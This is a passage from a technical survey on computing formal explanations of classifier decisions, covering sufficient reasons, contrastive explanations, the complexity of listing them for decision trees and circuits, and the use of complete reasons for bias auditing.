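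If Y is small, their algorithm for the first question is practical in principle. Each feature in a minimal hitting set must be the only one in the set that hits some hyperedge, because otherwise it could be removed. The algorithm tries every way of assigning such a hyperedge to each feature in Y. For each assignment, it bans the other features in these hyperedges and checks whether the remaining features still hit every hyperedge. For applicant 1111, the hyperedges are {x4}, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. Assigning {x1, x2} to x2 and {x1, x3} to x3 bans only x1, and {x2, x3, x4} still hits every hyperedge, so some reason contains both x2 and x3. No reason contains both x1 and x2, because the only hyperedge containing x2 also contains x1, so assigning it to x2 bans x1. The number of assignments grows exponentially with the size of Y, but the running time is polynomial for a fixed size.

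### Decision trees with easier lists

Dualization has faster algorithms for hypergraphs with small hyperedges. In a tree of depth d, no contrastive explanation has more than d features, so bounding the depth also bounds the size of the hyperedges. This case has limited use because a tree of depth d has at most 2^d − 1 tests, so fixing d also bounds the number of sufficient reasons, although the list can still be enormous.

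Deep trees can also have small contrastive explanations. In the chain described earlier, no contrastive explanation has more than two features, however long the chain is. *Transversal Rank, Conformality and Enumeration* (Schirneck, 2026) gives the best known time bound for listing minimal hitting sets when each hyperedge has at most r elements. After i minimal hitting sets have been found, finding the next takes on the order of i^(r+2) steps times the number of elements. This is incremental polynomial time for every fixed r, but for r = 3 and i = 100, i^(r+2) is 10 billion.

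Listing is also easier when all sufficient reasons are short. Suppose a tree has n features, a decision has m contrastive explanations, and each feature occurs in at most D of them. If no reason has more than r features, Schirneck's new algorithm lists the reasons with a delay of at most about D^(r−1)·m·n² steps. The algorithm does not need r as an input. Unlike the bound for small hyperedges, this bound does not grow with the number of reasons already found.

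A more general condition uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a hypergraph, which is the size of its largest shattered set. A set U of elements is shattered if every subset of U, including the empty set, is the intersection of U with some hyperedge. The hypergraph for applicant 1111 has VC dimension 1. Its hyperedges shatter {x2}, since {x1, x2} contains x2 and {x4} does not. Shattering a set of two elements would take at least four hyperedges, and there are only three.

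*Enumeration of minimal transversals of hypergraphs of bounded VC-dimension* (Mary, 2026) proves that dualization takes incremental polynomial time if the VC-dimension is at most a fixed constant. This result covers hyperedges of bounded size, because a shattered set must lie inside a hyperedge. It also covers large hyperedges if any two share only a few elements.

On a decision tree, Mary's algorithm uses the duality in reverse. If the known list of sufficient reasons is incomplete, then either some contrastive explanation is not a minimal hitting set of the known reasons, or some minimal hitting set T of the known reasons is not a contrastive explanation. In the first case, the algorithm quickly finds a missing reason. In the second, the features outside T contain a missing reason.

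To find T, the algorithm uses a number k larger than the VC-dimension. It first looks for a T whose overlap with some group of k features differs from every contrastive explanation's overlap with that group. For fixed k, there are polynomially many groups and overlaps to try, and the method of assigning hyperedges described above can check each. Any other T overlaps each group of k features in the same way as some contrastive explanation. Because the VC-dimension is below k, at most on the order of n^k sets have this property, so the algorithm can test them all.

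A hypergraph with m hyperedges has VC-dimension at most log2(m), because shattering k elements requires 2^k hyperedges. Mary's algorithm therefore runs in quasi-polynomial time on every decision tree. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, the hypergraphs that make dualization hard must have unbounded VC-dimension.

The table compares the three representations. "Output-polynomial" and "quasi-polynomial" are measured against the combined size of the input and the requested list. Entries without an "if" hold without any unproved assumption. SH stands for the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

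| Task | Decision tree | OBDD | dec-DNNF circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Not polynomial if P ≠ NP | Not polynomial if P ≠ NP | Not polynomial if P ≠ NP |
| All prime implicants | Incremental polynomial time | Incremental polynomial time | Incremental polynomial time |
| All contrastive explanations | Polynomial time | Not output-polynomial if P ≠ NP | Not output-polynomial if P ≠ NP |
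| All sufficient reasons | Quasi-polynomial time; not output-polynomial if SH holds | Not output-polynomial if P ≠ NP; not quasi-polynomial if SH holds | Not output-polynomial if P ≠ NP; not quasi-polynomial if SH holds |
| All sufficient reasons, monotone function | Polynomial time | Incremental polynomial time | Incremental polynomial time |
| Is a feature relevant? | Polynomial time | Not polynomial if P ≠ NP | Not polynomial if P ≠ NP |
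| Is a feature necessary? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

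## What can be computed instead of the full list, and what it guarantees

When the sufficient reasons for a decision are too many to list or too hard to find, a program can instead compute some of the reasons, all the contrastive explanations for a decision tree, a single formula that represents every reason, the share of reasons that contain a given feature, or only the smallest reasons. These substitutes support different claims about the decision, and only some of them have a polynomial time bound.

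### Some of the reasons

The joint generation method described earlier repeatedly searches for a set of features that overlaps every known contrastive explanation and contains no known sufficient reason. Huang and colleagues use a SAT solver for this search, a program that looks for variable values that make a CNF formula true. Their algorithm adapts MARCO, a method for listing minimal sets of contradictory constraints.

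The formula has a variable pi for each feature xi, which is true if the feature belongs to the set. Each known contrastive explanation adds a clause that requires at least one of its features, and each known reason adds one that excludes at least one of its features. The program turns each set that the solver returns into a new explanation, as before. Each explanation takes one solver call plus polynomial time.

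For applicant 1111, the search ends with the formula

p4 ∧ (p1 ∨ p2) ∧ (p1 ∨ p3) ∧ (¬p1 ∨ ¬p4) ∧ (¬p2 ∨ ¬p3 ∨ ¬p4).

The first clause makes p4 true, so p1 must be false. Then p2 and p3 must both be true, which contradicts the last clause. The formula has no solution, so both lists are complete.

If the user stops before the list is complete, every reason found so far is still correct, because the greedy algorithm has checked it. A partial list can therefore prove that some reason has a property, such as not mentioning the applicant's hometown. Proving that all reasons have the property, or that none do, requires running the solver until it finds no further set.

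Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on 19 public datasets with 6 to 334 Boolean features. They trained decision trees and converted them into d-DNNF circuits and sentential decision diagrams. Listing all explanations of both kinds took less than a second with the circuits and less than 0.2 seconds with the diagrams, not counting the conversion. But the problems were small, with at most 427 nodes in a circuit and 34 sufficient reasons for a decision. Huang and colleagues warn that the solver calls could dominate the running time if the number of explanations were exponential.

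Anchor is a heuristic program whose explanations have no formal guarantee. On the dataset with 334 features, it needed 58 seconds on average for one explanation, while computing the complete lists took 0.003 seconds. The circuit for that dataset had only 38 nodes.

For a decision tree, the program can compute all contrastive explanations and add their clauses before the first solver call, as Izza and colleagues propose. Every solver call except the last then leads to a new sufficient reason. With a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies as many optional clauses as possible, the program can also list the reasons from shortest to longest. A SAT solver may need exponential time, while the Fredman-Khachiyan algorithms run in quasi-polynomial time. However, Izza and colleagues cite evidence that solvers do better in practice.

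They applied this approach to reasons within the instance's path through the tree. They found between 1 and 39 reasons per path on 18 paths from six large datasets. One path of length 42, in a tree with 9,969 nodes, contained nine reasons with 10 to 14 features each. A complete list of the reasons within a path can still omit other reasons for the decision, as it would for applicant 1111.

### All contrastive explanations

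For a decision tree, a program can compute the full list of contrastive explanations in polynomial time. Any change that reverses the decision must include all the features of at least one explanation on the list. A set of features forces the decision exactly when it shares a feature with every explanation, so the list can also be used to check any given set.

Lists of contrastive explanations are usually manageable. Audemard and colleagues trained trees with about 12,900 nodes on Adult, a dataset about people's incomes. The median decision had 201 contrastive explanations and none had more than 470, while at least one decision had more than 10^25 sufficient reasons. The median contrastive explanation had four features.

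Two hundred explanations are still a lot to read, so a user may want only the shortest. Darwiche and Ji give an output-polynomial algorithm for listing these. It also works on OBDDs, although listing all contrastive explanations of an OBDD is hard. The algorithm first computes, for each node, the smallest number of features that must change, and ignores any branch that needs more. All the sets it combines at a node then have the same size, so none can contain another and it never has to discard redundant sets. Across their fifteen benchmarks, the average number of shortest explanations per decision ranged from 1.8 to 23.7, and the algorithm always finished within the 60-second limit. A standard algorithm for listing all contrastive explanations also finished on every tree, but it exceeded the limit on 19 decisions of two large decision graphs.

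When a feature has more than two values, a contrastive explanation guarantees only that some new values of the features it contains would reverse the decision. Darwiche and Ji describe an applicant with a low test score and medium grades who failed both the essay and the interview. Grades and essay together form a contrastive explanation for the rejection. With a successful essay, the applicant would have been admitted if the grades were high, but not if they were low.

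### One formula for all the reasons

Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as the disjunction of all its sufficient reasons. Writing out that disjunction would mean listing every reason, but they show how to construct an equivalent formula in linear time from a dec-DNNF circuit without finding any individual reason. The prime implicants of this formula are exactly the sufficient reasons. If the decision is a rejection, the method needs a circuit for the classifier's negation.

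For trees and OBDDs, Darwiche and Ji give a direct construction that starts at the leaves. A leaf with the same decision as the instance becomes 1, and any other leaf becomes 0. At a node that tests x, let g be the formula for the branch that the instance takes and h the formula for the other branch. The formula for the node is

g ∧ (x ∨ h),

where x stands for the instance's value of the feature. The instance's own branch must force the decision. In addition, either the value of x is fixed or the other branch forces the decision too.

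For applicant 1111, the loan tree gives

x4 ∧ (x3 ∨ (x1 ∧ x4)) ∧ (x2 ∨ (x1 ∧ x4)).

Its prime implicants are x1 ∧ x4 and x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4, the two sufficient reasons.

The formula contains one such step per test, and parts of an OBDD that share a node also share its formula. The formula can therefore be much smaller than both lists. The rule with 20 guarantors has more than a million contrastive explanations but a formula of only 40 steps, and the chain with 41 tests has more than a million sufficient reasons but a formula of only 41 steps.

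Darwiche and Hirth use the complete reason to detect bias. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender or ethnicity, can reverse it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason contains at least one protected feature. To test this, a program can set the unprotected features in the formula for the complete reason to 1 and the protected ones to 0. The decision is biased if the result is 0.

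One example is a classifier that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Gender and hometown are protected features. Bob is a man with good grades from a rich hometown who did not pass the exam. His admission has two sufficient reasons, {grades, gender} and {grades, hometown}. Neither protected feature is in both reasons, so changing only one would not affect the decision. But each reason contains a protected feature, so the decision is biased. A woman with the same grades and exam result from a hometown that is not rich would be rejected.

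Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. The reasons for her admission are {grades, exam} and {grades, hometown}. This decision is unbiased because her grades and exam result are sufficient without her hometown, the protected feature. But the second reason includes hometown, and Darwiche and Hirth prove that if any reason for any decision contains a protected feature, the classifier makes a biased decision about someone. Here, two applicants with good grades who failed the exam get different decisions if only one of them comes from a rich hometown.

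To find this second kind of evidence, an auditor has to determine whether hometown occurs in any of Lisa's reasons. This is the relevance question, which is easy for decision trees but NP-hard for OBDDs, as shown earlier. A compact formula for all the reasons therefore does not make every question about them easy.

The formula can also show whether two instances received the same decision for a common reason. Another instance satisfies the complete reason exactly when it agrees with at least one of the sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Hirth consider a classifier that admits applicants who passed the exam and have at least one of a previous application, good grades or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are low. The complete reason for his admission is that he passed the exam and has either applied before or has work experience.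 Susan passed the exam and has good grades, but she is a first-time applicant without work experience. The classifier admits her too, but she does not satisfy Greg's complete reason, so the two admissions have no sufficient reason in common.

### How many reasons contain a feature

On a decision tree, Audemard and colleagues compute all necessary and relevant features in time proportional to (n + s)·s, where n is the number of features and s the number of nodes. Every reason contains all the necessary features and only relevant ones, so two reasons can differ only on features that are relevant but not necessary. If there are few of these, no reason can be very different from the one the user has seen, but in the trees for the digits 4 and 9 there are typically dozens.

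Audemard and colleagues rank the features in between by computing the share of sufficient reasons that contain each one, which they call its explanatory importance. For applicant 1111, this share is 1 for x4 and 1/2 for each of the other three features.

They compute these shares by model counting, that is, by counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. The formula must have exactly one satisfying assignment for each sufficient reason. With a variable for each feature that is true if the reason contains it, two kinds of conditions are enough:

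- The chosen features include at least one from every contrastive explanation.
- For every chosen feature, some contrastive explanation contains that feature and no other chosen one.

The first condition makes the set a hitting set, and the second makes it minimal. Audemard and colleagues pass a formula of this kind to D4, which compiles it into a d-DNNF circuit. A program can count the satisfying assignments in one sweep through the circuit. It then counts again with a feature's variable set to true and divides the second count by the first to get that feature's share.

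The result is exact, but the circuit may be exponentially larger than the tree. With a limit of 100 seconds per decision, the computation finished for every decision tested on 87 of the 90 datasets, and the median time on each of these was at most one second. It did not finish for 203 of 1,000 decisions on Adult, or for 150 and 336 of 1,000 on two bank marketing datasets. One decision for which it did finish, on the loan dataset, had about 9.4 × 10^30 sufficient reasons, far too many to list.

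The Python library PyXAI has functions for these tasks. In its documentation, *Sufficient Reasons* gives an example from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The decision tree has 574 nodes and tests 48 conditions on 11 features. The prediction for one defendant has 15 sufficient reasons. All 15 include the defendant's value for a score, 12 include that the defendant is not under 25, and five include that the defendant is not female.

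A share of 1 means that the feature is necessary, and a share of 0 means that it is not relevant. A share in between does not measure the feature's influence, because every reason counts equally, even if one has two features and another has twenty.

The shares of single features also don't show which features occur in the same reasons. COMPAS records ethnicity in several features. In the example, four of them occur in 4, 7, 7 and 5 of the 15 reasons, so ethnicity could appear in as few as seven reasons or in all 15. If it appears in all 15, the prediction is biased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense. To find out, one can fix all features other than ethnicity and test once whether they force the prediction.

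### Only the smallest reasons

Finding a smallest sufficient reason is hard in the worst case, but two methods often work well in practice. Audemard and colleagues use a MaxSAT solver. The mandatory clauses require at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, and each optional clause is satisfied by leaving out one feature. After finding one smallest reason, the program excludes it and searches for others of the same size. Excluding decisions with more than 10,000 smallest reasons, the median time to list them all was more than a second on only two of the 90 datasets.

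Darwiche and Ji instead search the formula for the complete reason, looking for implicants with at most k literals. They start with k = 0 and increase k until they find one. At an AND node, the algorithm first finds short implicants of one input. For each of these, it searches the other input, taking into account the literals already chosen and keeping the total to at most k. For applicant 1111, it finds nothing at k = 0 or k = 1 and finds {x1, x4} at k = 2.

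They compared this algorithm with a standard one that lists all sufficient reasons, using ten decision trees and five decision graphs compiled from Bayesian networks. The tests covered 13,963 decisions with a limit of 60 seconds each. The standard algorithm ran out of time on 2,222 decisions (16%), and the algorithm for the smallest reasons ran out on 37 (0.3%). The table shows seven of the fifteen benchmarks, with up to 1,000 decisions each. The averages include only decisions that both algorithms completed, so they probably understate the typical length of the full list.

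| Benchmark | Nodes | All reasons (average) | Timeouts | Smallest reasons (average) | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| compas | 55 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| adult | 726 | 2.8 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| gisette | 231 | 3,288.4 | 486 | 95.5 | 0 |
| fash-mnist | 6,681 | 1,851.6 | 657 | 7.5 | 8 |
| ohscal.wc | 1,761 | 787.1 | 225 | 86.2 | 21 |
| math-skills | 3,693,629 | 9.6 | 26 | 7.6 | 0 |
| mooring | 14,468 | 145.4 | 14 | 20.9 | 7 |

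Restricting the search to the smallest reasons is not always faster. On mooring, it took 4.0 seconds on average, while finding all the reasons took 2.4.

The lists for compas and adult are much shorter than those Audemard and colleagues found, where decisions had a median of 16 reasons on compas and sometimes more than 10^25 on adult. One difference is that Darwiche and Ji used pruned trees, and their tree for adult has 726 nodes instead of about 12,900. They also treat a number such as age as one feature with several ranges, while Audemard and colleagues use a separate Boolean feature for each threshold. The number of reasons therefore depends on how developers train a model and encode its features, as well as on the task.

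A finished search proves that no sufficient reason is shorter than those listed and that the list contains every reason of the smallest size. The list leaves out features that occur only in longer reasons. For applicant 1111, the only smallest reason is {x1, x4}, so the list omits savings and a guarantor. Both are still relevant to the approval, because they are part of the other reason, which would be enough for approval if the applicant lost their income.

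### Probabilistic explanations and query languages

Some researchers think the definition of a sufficient reason is too strict. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports a common criticism that explanations with absolute guarantees can be too large or uninformative. The usual remedy is to require only that the decision stay the same with a given probability. As described earlier, this weaker requirement makes even a minimal explanation of a single decision hard to find for decision trees.

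Bassan and colleagues show that the problem becomes easier if the explanation concerns the classifier as a whole. They measure a set S of features by the probability that two applicants get the same decision, where the first is picked at random and the second is picked at random from those who match the first on S. For the loan rule, with all 16 instances equally likely, this probability is 57% if S is empty, 77% if S contains only the credit record, and 91% if it also contains income.

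Adding a feature to S can never lower this probability. Among the applicants who share certain values on S, let p be the fraction that the bank approves. Two random applicants from this group get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². Adding a feature splits the group in two, and because this function is convex, its average over the two parts is at least as large as before. The greedy algorithm therefore finds a minimal set for a decision tree in polynomial time. It even works for neural networks if a fixed dataset determines the probabilities.

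Such an explanation is guaranteed to be accurate only on average. Applicant 0111 has no income but has savings, a guarantor and a clean record, so the bank approves the loan. Of the four instances with no income and a clean record, this is the only one the bank approves. Income and credit record explain the bank's decisions well on average, but they suggest the wrong decision for this applicant.

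Another alternative to a list is a query language, in which the user states precisely what they want to know and a general program finds the answer. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, show that an earlier language, FOIL, cannot express the notion of a smallest sufficient reason, even for decision trees. Some FOIL queries are also extremely hard to answer on trees. For each level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with NP, some query is at least as hard as every problem in that level.

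The new language EXPLAINER adds a way to compare terms by their number of features and limits how users can combine conditions. Users can write queries about sufficient reasons, contrastive explanations, and necessary or relevant features. Each query can be answered with a fixed number of SAT solver calls, however large the classifier is. This holds for every representation in which a program can quickly test whether a term forces a decision, including d-DNNF circuits. With a related language, Opt-FOIL, users can compute an explanation that is best under an order they choose, such as one with the fewest features, using a polynomial number of solver calls. These results limit the number of calls but not the time each one takes, which may be exponential.

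### Whether an auditor needs the full list

Audemard and colleagues consider a single reason not informative enough, because the others may be very different, but they also doubt that anyone could understand a huge set of reasons.

Darwiche and Hirth criticize an older approach that may omit some prime implicants because the others already describe the whole function, and they give an example where the incomplete list could mislead an auditor. The rule "if z then x else y" approves an instance in which all three features are 1. This decision has the sufficient reasons {x, z} and {x, y}, but the older approach may return only {x, z}. If z is a protected feature, the decision is unbiased because {x, y} forces approval without z, but an auditor who sees only {x, z} might conclude that it is biased.

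In this case the auditor needs to know about the second reason, but does not need the full list. It is enough to check whether some sufficient reason does not include z, which takes one test of the other features, as shown earlier. If such a reason exists, the greedy algorithm can then produce one. This takes at most one test per feature in total, even for the handwritten-digit decisions that have hundreds of trillions of reasons.

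The same method works for a group of features. For applicant 1111, removing both income and savings leaves {x3, x4}, which does not force approval. This one test proves, without the complete list, that every sufficient reason contains income or savings.

The question is easy because removing more features from a set that avoids z can't add z, so the greedy algorithm can shrink the set and the result will still avoid z. If the auditor instead wants a reason that contains z, the greedy algorithm may remove it. Deciding whether such a reason exists is the relevance problem, which is hard for some representations.

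A SAT solver can still answer such questions without a list. If a program can quickly check whether a given reason has a certain property, then deciding whether any reason has it is a problem in NP, so one solver call is enough, though it may take a long time. If the solver finds no such reason, none exists, and the auditor has ruled out that kind of reason without seeing every reason.

The best argument for a full list is that auditors may not know in advance what to look for. A doctor might read the reasons for a diagnosis to find any that are medically absurd, and it may be impossible to define "absurd" precisely enough for a program. But reading every reason is realistic only if there are few of them, perhaps dozens, as in the lists that Huang and colleagues computed in under a second. When the list is longer, the doctor can inspect the relevant features and the contrastive explanations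 instead, which are shorter. Contrastive explanations were enough to expose the flaw in Ignatiev and colleagues' digit classifier.

### Long lists and hard searches

In practice, the main obstacle to listing all reasons seems to be their number. A faster dualization algorithm would not make it feasible to list 10^30 reasons. Huang and colleagues completed all their lists despite the hardness of dualization. The hard cases in the proof have a very different structure from the trees in these experiments.

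The timeouts in Darwiche and Ji's experiment are harder to interpret. On most benchmarks with many timeouts, the completed decisions had hundreds or thousands of reasons, so the unfinished lists were probably long too. But on math-skills, the completed decisions had fewer than ten reasons on average, and the standard algorithm still timed out on 26 others. That algorithm works through the formula for the complete reason node by node, so it may store many terms that later prove redundant. We cannot tell from a timeout alone whether the final list was long, the intermediate lists were long, or the decision graph, with its 3.7 million nodes, was too large.

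The hardness result mainly limits what a developer can promise. A bank that uses a decision tree can promise to check whether the unprotected features force each decision, with each check taking time proportional to the size of the tree, but if the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, it cannot promise to list every sufficient reason in time polynomial in the size of the tree and the list. SAT-based methods may finish quickly on all the bank's current trees and still take far longer on the next one, even if its decisions have few reasons.
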